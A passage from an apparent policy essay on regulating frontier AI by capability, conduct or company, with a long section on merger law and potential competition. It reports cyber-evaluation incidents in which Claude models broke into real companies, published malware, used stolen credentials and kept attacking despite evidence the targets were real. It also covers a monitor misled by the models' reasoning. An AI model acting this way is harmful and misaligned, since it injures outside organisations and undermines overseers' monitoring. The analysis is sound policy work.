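The moral argument is that people should answer for what they do. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to drugs, whether or not the person had used or possessed any in the state. Punishing a developer for what its model can do looks similar, particularly when the developer did not plan the ability, as Anthropic reports of Mythos Preview's skill at attacks. But Anthropic chose to train the model, and criminal law already covers some conduct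 that precedes harm, such as possession and preparation. More importantly, the moral argument is strong against penalties for ability but weak against precautions, such as orders to test a model or guard its weights, because these orders are not punishments. The state similarly requires pharmacists to lock up dangerous drugs even if they have never harmed anyone.

### Harm that no developer intended

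The main objection is that harm can come from theft, accident or a model's own behaviour, whatever the developer intended. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a model's own behaviour turned routine tests into attacks on third parties.

All four happened during security exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have, because the aim was to measure their full ability. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, and that neither company knew.

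Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the business's data. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the business was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this fourth case only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group that is investigating all four.

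On July 30, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had described their surroundings as a simulation, and the company largely accepted this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have inferred what a model believed from the model's statements alone. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident and added evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt at concealment. In reruns of the internal model's case, most copies continued the attack, so the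 original model's decision to stop may have been luck.

Stated reasons misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors as well as its staff. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. A company's stated reasons could mislead regulators in a similar way, and regulators cannot rerun the company's decisions with different evidence to see whether its behaviour changes.

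Under the Model Penal Code's definitions, Anthropic had no purpose to attack anyone. It is also hard to call the company reckless, since it did not know about the open connection. Negligence fits better, because Anthropic names precautions that would have helped, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. A developer that skipped those checks today could not claim to be unaware of the risk, because it would have read about these incidents and OpenAI's at Hugging Face.

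The incidents weaken the case for rules about intent much more than the case for rules about conduct. A government could require developers to isolate dangerous tests without proving anything about their motives, although it would first have to decide which models are capable enough to need isolation. It could not have relied on complaints from the victims, because when Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in the first report, neither had noticed the intrusion.

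## What AI laws attach their duties to

A government that required developers to isolate dangerous tests, such as the ones in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies, would have to specify which developers the rule covers and what triggers the duty. Under most AI rules that governments have written since 2024, a stand-in for capability, usually training compute, determines who is covered, and an act, usually a release, determines when the duties begin. The table compares the main rules and includes three bills in the US Congress: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA) of September 2025, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), both from July.

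| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who or what it covers | What starts the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Placing the model on the EU market; notice to regulators is due earlier |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Release to a third party; large developers also report on internal use every quarter |
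| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, plus registration |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect, but voluntary for developers | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | A plan to release the model to trusted partners |
| AIREA | Bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | An official request for materials; deployment outside the company |
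| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties with higher revenue and AI spending | Release, for the basic report; size, for audits and registration; imminent catastrophic risk, for emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Systems that took over $100 million of compute and earn at least $500 million a year | Coverage, for keeping an off switch; an incident, for a shutdown order |

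The executive order comes closest to regulating ability itself, and the shutdown orders in the Kill Switch Act come closest to applying only after harm occurs. Revenue is harder to classify. It pays for chips and staff, so it is some evidence of capability, but companies earn it by selling things, and a developer that keeps its models to itself may have none. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, would probably fall below every revenue threshold in the table.

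### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some uses of AI directly, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and presumes that one of these poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, although it is well below the American limit of 10²⁶.

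The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit, for example because of its abilities or number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the limit or of learning that it will, which may be during training. This duty comes closer than any other now in force to depending on capability alone.

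The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, which normally means offering them to customers there. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that the duties also cover most internally deployed models. The Act applies to AI systems that a company "puts into service", including for its own use. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. Connecting a model to tools and company files would usually count as building it into a system.

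The same recital exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but adds that the obligations for models with systemic risk should always apply. That supports Kwon and Casper's reading. Still, recitals only guide interpretation, and a company with a valuable internal model would have good reason to contest them.

The Act's research exemption covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think a model built to study deception in AI would qualify, but one that speeds up work on the company's next product would not. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but they read that exemption as ending when internal deployment begins.

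Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before launch, but they define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. They owe a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. If internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the report would arguably be due then too. Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect that, for models used only internally, regulators will mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process.

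The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started training one and intend to use that many. A company's plans can therefore bring it under the law before the model is finished. The company's first substantial duty comes later, when it makes a new model available to a third party and must publish a report on it.

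Companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a commitment in the framework can violate state law. California's attorney general can now go to court over disputes such as the allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards its rating called for. The state could win up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

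SB 53 also covers internal use more directly than the EU's law does. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight while staff are using it. Every three months, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of such risks. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul objected at the time that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance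 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, uses California's revenue threshold instead. A start-up that has spent $200 million on compute but has almost no revenue would have been a large developer under the original law but is not one now.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

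New York will be stricter than California in two respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers will also have to register with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies the law covers.

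### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It instructs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. The designation does not depend on the company's size or the amount of compute.

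Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. The government's access comes before the first outside release, even if the public never gets the model. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, the government could have examined the model before Apple or Microsoft received it.

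The order disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so participation is formally optional. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. But developers may feel pressure to take part, because the export-control order against Anthropic came only ten days after this one.

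Because the test is secret, a developer cannot predict whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot check that the NSA treats rival companies alike. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret test with the EU's published criteria, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the designation, where one might expect a civilian body. However, a public test of attack skills would show adversaries what the government is worried about and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. The test also covers only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at breaking into computers but very good at helping people make pathogens.

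### Three bills in Congress

Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's record of the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925* (2026), showed the bill still in committee that month. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

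AIREA, the oldest of the three, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that did not comply would be barred from deploying their models, but the bill defines deployment as giving somebody access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company that used such a model only internally would be required to hand over these materials but would face no enforcement if it withheld them.

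The FRONTIER Act is more ambitious. Its sponsors, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, developed it as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Every developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun to, would have to publish a report when it deploys a new one. A developer would count as "large" if over three years it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, and a licensed verification organisation would assess its safety measures at least every six months.

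The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a company with no sales would escape them however much it spent. That seems a mistake if the purpose is to find dangerous developers, because spending on AI development is a better indicator of what a company could build than its sales are. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold.

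Like SB 53, the bill ties its basic report to a release, but a developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later. This exception might have covered the weeks when Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview before the April announcement. If the partners were mainly evaluating the model, giving them access would not have counted as deployment.

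The bill's emergency powers depend much less on what the developer has done. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain crimes or attacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The secretary could therefore stop a training run before anyone has used the model, but would need to make written factual findings, which is hard when nobody can test the model yet.

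In August, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to add language on containing models during tests because of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of compute at market prices, the company offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model until the year after its launch, unless officials counted it and its predecessors as one system.

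*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the bill's text, however, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A test result showing that a model could do these things would not be sufficient grounds for a shutdown.

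The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is excluded only if it takes place in a controlled environment, but other structured testing doesn't have to meet that condition. Anthropic could therefore argue that its models' attacks on outside companies don't count as incidents under the bill, because they all began in structured tests. The sponsors presumably wanted to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, and they could do so by excluding only tests that harm nobody outside.

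### Models that stay inside the company

AI laws borrow much of their structure from product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it. Kwon and Casper studied how four of these rules (the EU's Act and Code together, SB 53, RAISE and AIREA) handle models that a company uses but does not sell. They found three gaps as of January 2026.

The scope of the rules is often unclear. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to use it "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". A model that 30 engineers use every day might qualify, and so might one that runs a single important system with hardly any human users. A company can postpone the question of whether its use is extensive by describing all its internal work as testing.

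Assessments also go out of date, because a developer can keep changing an internal model without launching a new version. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to reassess a model when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". Suppose a developer assesses a coding model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, even though none of the changes seemed material to the people making them.

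Regulators may not know that an internal model exists, because it doesn't attract customers, journalists and independent testers as a public product does. AIREA would let regulators demand a developer's weights and data, but only if they already knew which developer to ask. New York's register will identify the companies but not the models they use. California's quarterly summaries reveal more, but the state has no independent way to check them.

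The FRONTIER Act, introduced six months after Kwon and Casper's analysis, would close some of these gaps for the largest companies. Verifiers would have access to these companies' records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use of models as well as releases. If a change in a model invalidated their earlier findings, they would have seven days to report it. Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier. Examining internal use matters more as developers rely on AI for their own research, and laws that apply mainly at release may give developers a reason not to release their best models.

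### Uses, models or companies

These drafting choices reflect a dispute about what governments should regulate. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argues for regulating uses. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, the law should permit the motor and regulate bombs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a related argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on large AI models. He objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but mainly requires disclosure.

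The best argument for this approach is that most harms depend on context. A bank regulator understands loans and a medical regulator understands diagnosis, so each can set sensible rules for AI in its own field. Developers can experiment freely, and nobody has to guess which abilities will be dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reply that some of the worst dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, arise during training. Users can seldom detect these traits and may be the victims. Rules about use can also be more burdensome than rules about models, because there are so many uses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected access to jobs, insurance or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it might have covered a small business that advertised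 a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The objection is partly to careless drafting, and a narrower bill could avoid it. But no rule about customers' uses would have prevented the attacks during Anthropic's tests, because no customer was involved.

Supporters of regulating models include Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, and Anderljung and colleagues, whose 2023 white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models. There are few such models and many millions of users, so fixing a fault once, before it spreads, is more efficient. This approach also avoids regulating the users. SB 1047 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

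The usual reply is that training compute is a poor measure of ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. They also ask whether the count should include compute wasted when a training run fails and the company restarts it from a saved copy, or compute that one model used to write training data for another. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, they ask whether a model built to that design with little compute is covered too. A law could settle all these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would adjust their plans to the answers.

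A law could instead make the dangerous ability itself the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers would then avoid looking for it. The classified test in Executive Order 14409 partly avoids this problem because the government designs it, though developers still have to come forward. The criticisms of compute thresholds are more damaging to a law that treats 10²⁶ operations as a measure of danger than to one that, like the EU's, uses compute as a first filter and lets officials add or remove models.

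Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of features of the company itself. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier developers to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make its products risky overnight, so governments supervise the bank as a whole. An AI developer can likewise create risks that are not properties of any one model. It might let a spy steal an important training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use an internal model to trade on financial markets.

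The approach also removes some questions of definition. When a rule applies to models, a company and its regulator may argue over whether an updated model is new enough to need a report. If the rule applied to the company instead, the developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or using. That would help with the out-of-date assessments that Kwon and Casper describe, provided the developer looks for such abilities and reports them honestly.

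Large companies might split themselves up to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one, and there are so few frontier companies that evasion would be obvious. They give more weight to the objection that the trigger would miss dangerous developers that are not large.

A firm of 40 people could download a published model and spend $30 million training it to find software flaws, until it is as good at attacks as Mythos Preview. The firm would be far below $1 billion in spending and $500 million in revenue, so a rule based on either would not cover it. It might count as an ordinary frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act if the original training run took more than 10²⁶ operations and counts towards its total, but it would not have to hire an auditor or report on internal use. The NSA's test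 would identify the model as dangerous only if the firm submitted it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. If such systems became common, governments might have to restrict who could possess them, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more confidence in making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack. In a footnote, they allow for a second trigger that would cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, though they would use it cautiously.

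Using both a spending threshold and the ability trigger looks better than using either alone. The threshold would cover the largest companies without any argument about test scores, and the ability trigger would cover the 40-person firm. Someone would still have to notice that firm, and until it sold or published something, probably only its staff, its investors and perhaps the company that rents it computers would know about its model.

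## Merger law and firms that could enter a market

American competition authorities have been trying since the 1960s to prove in court what a company could do but has not done. The problem arises when a company buys a firm in a market where the buyer does not yet compete. If the buyer would otherwise have built a rival product, the merger deprives customers of a future competitor, and the authorities have to show that the buyer would have entered the market. Judges in these cases have had to decide how strongly a company's money and engineers count as evidence that it would have done so. An AI regulator faces nearly the same question when it assesses a developer that has released nothing.

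Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" allows a court to act on a prediction, before any customer has paid a higher price. But the Supreme Court has read the section as covering probabilities, not "ephemeral possibilities", and most disputes about potential entrants are over whether the authorities have proved a probability or only a possibility.

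### Two theories

Suppose three cement companies supply a region, and a large producer nearby sells nothing there. If that producer was about to build a depot in the region but buys one of the three companies instead, customers lose the fourth supplier they would have had. Lawyers call this theory of harm actual potential competition.

The other theory, perceived potential competition, concerns the neighbour's effect on prices today. The three companies may be charging $100 a tonne instead of $120 because they believe the neighbour would move in at the higher price. Once the neighbour owns one of them, they no longer have that worry and can raise the price at once. The theory applies even if the neighbour never planned to build a depot, as long as the three companies thought it might.

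Both theories apply only to concentrated markets, because one more seller changes little where many already compete hard. The outsider must also be one of only a few firms that could enter. If ten producers could build a depot equally well, nine potential entrants remain after the purchase.

In *FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made Procter give up its acquisition of Clorox, which sold almost half of the country's liquid bleach. Procter sold detergents to the same shops, and the Court considered it the most likely of the few firms that might enter the bleach market. The Court upheld the order even though Procter's staff had advised against starting a new bleach business because it would require heavy investment.

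In *United States v. Falstaff Brewing* (1973), the Supreme Court distinguished what a company intends from what its rivals believe. Falstaff, a large brewer that sold no beer in New England, had bought the leading brewer there. Falstaff's managers testified that they would never have entered the region any other way, and the trial judge believed them and dismissed the case. The Court sent it back because the judge should also have asked whether the possibility of Falstaff's entry had influenced the local brewers.

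A year later, in *United States v. Marine Bancorporation* (1974), the Court let a Seattle bank buy a smaller bank across the state in Spokane. The Seattle bank had ample money, but state law prevented it from opening branches in Spokane, and the other ways in were roundabout and unpromising. The Court said that a case based on actual potential competition requires the buyer to have "available feasible means" of entering the market without the purchase, and that its entry must be substantially likely to make the market less concentrated or bring some other significant benefit to competition.

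To prove harm to perceived potential competition, the authorities must show that the outsider's characteristics, capabilities and economic incentive make it look like an entrant, and that its presence has in fact restrained firms already in the market. *The Potential for Potential Competition after FTC v. Meta* (Moiseyev, Williams and Hardesty, 2023) notes that the Supreme Court has formally accepted only this theory. The Court has twice declined to decide whether the other theory, actual potential competition, is valid, so lower courts have largely developed the law on it.

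The government has lost nearly all of its cases on actual potential competition, and between the mid-1980s and 2015 it did not litigate any. In the 2015 case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to stop Steris from buying a rival, Synergy Health, a British company that sterilised medical products with radiation. Synergy had spent years on a plan to bring its technology to the United States, where only two firms offered such a service, and senior managers had approved parts of the plan. Synergy's witnesses testified that the company would have dropped the project because the expected returns were too low. The judge believed them and ruled for the companies.

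The outcome of the Steris case is troubling because those witnesses worked for a company that wanted the deal to go through. But companies do cancel projects, and a plan that has passed several internal reviews can still fail the last one. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's plans would have the same difficulty, because the developer could always say that it would not have gone ahead with them.

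### Meta and the fitness app

The FTC's next attempt concerned Meta, one of the richest companies in the world and a maker of virtual-reality headsets. In October 2021, Meta agreed to buy Within, the developer of a virtual-reality fitness app called Supernatural. Meta had no comparable app, and the FTC argued that it would have built one if it had been unable to buy Within.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2023), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted much of the agency's case. He agreed that virtual reality fitness apps form their own market, in which Supernatural took 82.4 percent of the revenue. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. The total here was 6,917, and the usual threshold for a highly concentrated market was 2,500. The remaining question was whether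 Meta would have entered the market on its own.

Earlier courts had disagreed about how certain it must be that the buyer would enter the market without the merger. One appeals court demanded "strict proof" of entry, and the FTC had once adopted a standard of "clear proof". Davila chose the more lenient "reasonable probability", but read it as a likelihood noticeably greater than 50 percent. He was wary because the theory requires a judge to predict whether the buyer would enter if the deal were blocked and then, based on that prediction, how its entry would affect the market.

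The two sides also disagreed about what kind of evidence counts. Objective evidence concerns a company's circumstances, such as its size, its skills and whether entry would be profitable. Subjective evidence concerns what its managers planned or said. The FTC wanted to win on objective evidence alone, while Meta stressed that it had never planned to enter by itself. Davila decided to start with the objective evidence and to consult the subjective evidence only if the first was weak, inconclusive or conflicting. Managers' statements could settle a doubt but could not override facts that directly contradicted them. He took this approach from Justice Thurgood Marshall's separate opinion in *Falstaff*.

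Objective evidence includes incentive as well as latent capability. A company may be able to enter a market but have no reason to, and a judge can often tell this from the likely costs and profits without reading the company's internal emails.

Nobody seriously disputed that Meta had the money to enter the market. It had spent more than $12.4 billion on virtual reality in its latest financial year, and it had plenty of engineers who could have written the software. But Meta pointed out that a successful app does not need a large team or great resources, and Davila agreed that the evidence supported this. Meta's money and engineers were therefore weak evidence that it, in particular, would enter.

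Davila gave more weight to what Meta lacked. It had no way to produce workouts, whereas Supernatural employed personal trainers, filmed them in its own studio and consulted experts with doctorates in the science of movement. A Meta planning document listed four functions the company would have to build: content development, instructors, studio production, and music rights and technology. Davila acknowledged that Meta might have found a partner, as another developer had with the fitness brand Les Mills, but he still counted the lack of these functions as evidence against entry.

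Meta had one concrete idea for entering the market without buying Within. It owned Beat Saber, a very popular game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, and some of its staff had long wanted a fitness version. In February 2021 the head of Meta's in-house studios thought of making one in partnership with the exercise company Peloton. He proposed this in a presentation called "Operation Twinkie", and a consultant offered to study the idea in about eight weeks for $23,500. The studio head never commissioned the study, and later testified that he had been busy with another acquisition. In September 2021, when talks with Within had stalled, another executive suggested a fitness version of Beat Saber instead, then remarked that the project would be difficult and delicate.

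The FTC also suggested that a company as determined as Meta would have found some way to enter the market. Davila called this theory, which relied on "some unspecified means" of entry, "impermissibly speculative" (quoted by the law firm Eimer Stahl, 2024). He also rejected the claim about perceived competition. According to Moiseyev and colleagues, the FTC offered evidence that Meta probably influenced the firms in the market, but Davila required proof that it actually had. He refused the injunction on January 31, 2023. *Meta/Within Merger Antitrust Opinion* (Cernak and Blanquez, 2023) reports that the FTC did not appeal and Meta completed the purchase.

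Davila's reasoning about Meta's missing abilities is the least convincing part of the decision. Within, a small company, started work on Supernatural in February 2019 and launched it in April 2020, so it had assembled the trainers, the studio and the music in 14 months. Meta could surely have done the same within two years if it had wanted to, so it had the latent capability to enter. The better reason for the FTC's defeat is that the legal test is whether a company would have entered, and Meta had shown little sign of choosing to. It had billions to spend on virtual reality but had not spent $23,500 to find out whether its best alternative would work.

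### Edwards and the two heart valves

Three years later the FTC won a case about products that were not yet on sale in the United States. More than 100,000 Americans have a severe form of aortic regurgitation, in which a heart valve fails to close and blood leaks backwards. Without treatment, nearly one in four dies within a year of diagnosis. The only approved treatment was open-heart surgery, which is too dangerous for many patients. Two small companies, JenaValve and JC Medical, were testing replacement valves that a doctor can insert through an artery.

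Edwards Lifesciences agreed to buy two much smaller companies, JC Medical and JenaValve, within two days in July 2024. *Federal Trade Commission v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the deals. Edwards paid $115 million for JC Medical and also invested $25 million in its parent company. At the time, companies had to report deals above $119.5 million to regulators in advance. The JC Medical purchase closed without a report, and JenaValve learned of it only afterwards. The JenaValve deal, priced at up to $945 million, was large enough to need a review, and in August 2025 the FTC sued to stop it.

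Edwards had far more general ability than either of the firms it was buying. It had made the first valve of this type to reach the American market, for a different heart disease, and it employed thousands of research engineers, compared with about twelve at JenaValve. Yet Edwards had looked into developing its own valve for regurgitation and had given up because it could not do so in a reasonable time. Ranking the two companies by staff and budget would therefore have wrongly placed Edwards ahead of JenaValve in its ability to develop this valve.

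The companies argued that there was no market, because no such valve was on sale in the United States and perhaps none ever would be. Judge Rudolph Contreras disagreed, and defined the market as the research, development and commercialisation of these valves. He knew of no earlier case that had recognised such a market before any product was available. But an appeals court had accepted a similar market for cancer tests in 2023, when one test was on sale and others were in development. He reasoned that if the law did not cover research until a product went on sale, it could not prevent harm to competition at an early stage.

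Contreras was more cautious about relying on the number of firms. The FTC wanted him to presume that the deal was illegal because it would combine the only two firms in the market. Courts allow that presumption for products on sale, where fewer sellers usually means higher prices. It is less clear that having fewer firms harms research, as the FTC itself had said in 1996, and a merger can sometimes speed up innovation by bringing complementary skills together. Contreras did not decide whether the presumption applied, because the FTC had other evidence.

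That evidence came mostly from the companies' own files. JC Medical's device, J-Valve, fit patients whose valves were too large for JenaValve's device, and in March 2024 JenaValve's managers told their board that they had to speed up work on a larger size. Another JenaValve presentation that month cited competition from J-Valve four times as a reason to start a new clinical trial sooner. JC Medical had supplied its valves to one hospital for free, at least at first. Even after the FTC sued, Edwards's chief executive told the J-Valve team to do anything possible to go faster. Patients were therefore already benefiting from the rivalry, although neither company had a product on sale.

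The companies also tried to turn the uncertainty of medical research into a defence. Valves like JenaValve's, which had already applied for approval, succeed about 80.5 percent of the time, and valves at J-Valve's stage about 60.9 percent of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$0.805 \times 0.609 \approx 0.49$$

which is just below one half. Edwards argued that a future monopoly was therefore too speculative to count. Contreras replied that one approval would be enough, because Edwards would then own the only valve on the market. He did not put a number on this, but on the same figures the chance of at least one approval is

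$$1 - (1 - 0.805)(1 - 0.609) \approx 0.92$$

So the same estimates gave a probability of slightly less than one half or more than nine in ten, depending on which event mattered. Forecasts of what an AI developer could do have the same weakness. A regulator could get very different answers depending on whether it asks for the chance that a particular company builds a dangerous model by a given date or the chance that any of several companies does.

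Edwards also argued that other companies could enter the market. Medtronic, for example, might buy a foreign valve and take it through American trials. Entry normally has to come within two or three years to count in a merger's favor. Experts for both sides agreed that approval takes an average of eight and a half years from the first trials, so a company that started now would probably finish around 2034. The merging companies' fastest scenario took four years and assumed that Medtronic would match the best time any firm had achieved at each stage. Contreras thought this optimistic.

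The FTC (2026) obtained its injunction on January 9, after a six-day trial. The companies abandoned the deal soon after, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Win Clarifies Antitrust Enforcement in Development Pipeline Deals* (2026). Weil's *FTC's first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger* describes the injunction as the agency's first court victory over a merger involving two healthcare products both still in development.

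### Why the projects proved more than the ability

In Meta's case, the judge had to predict whether the company would decide to enter the market. Edwards and JenaValve had decided to enter theirs years earlier and had spent heavily on doing so. Each had also put a working valve into patients, which removed most of the doubt about whether it had the skills and methods to make one.

An active project also affects other companies, and these effects leave evidence, such as the messages in which JenaValve's managers explained why they were hurrying. Nobody could produce comparable messages from Meta's rivals about an app that Meta had not started. Contreras treated the companies as present competitors in research rather than relying on either theory of potential competition, so the FTC did not have to prove that an outsider would enter the market.

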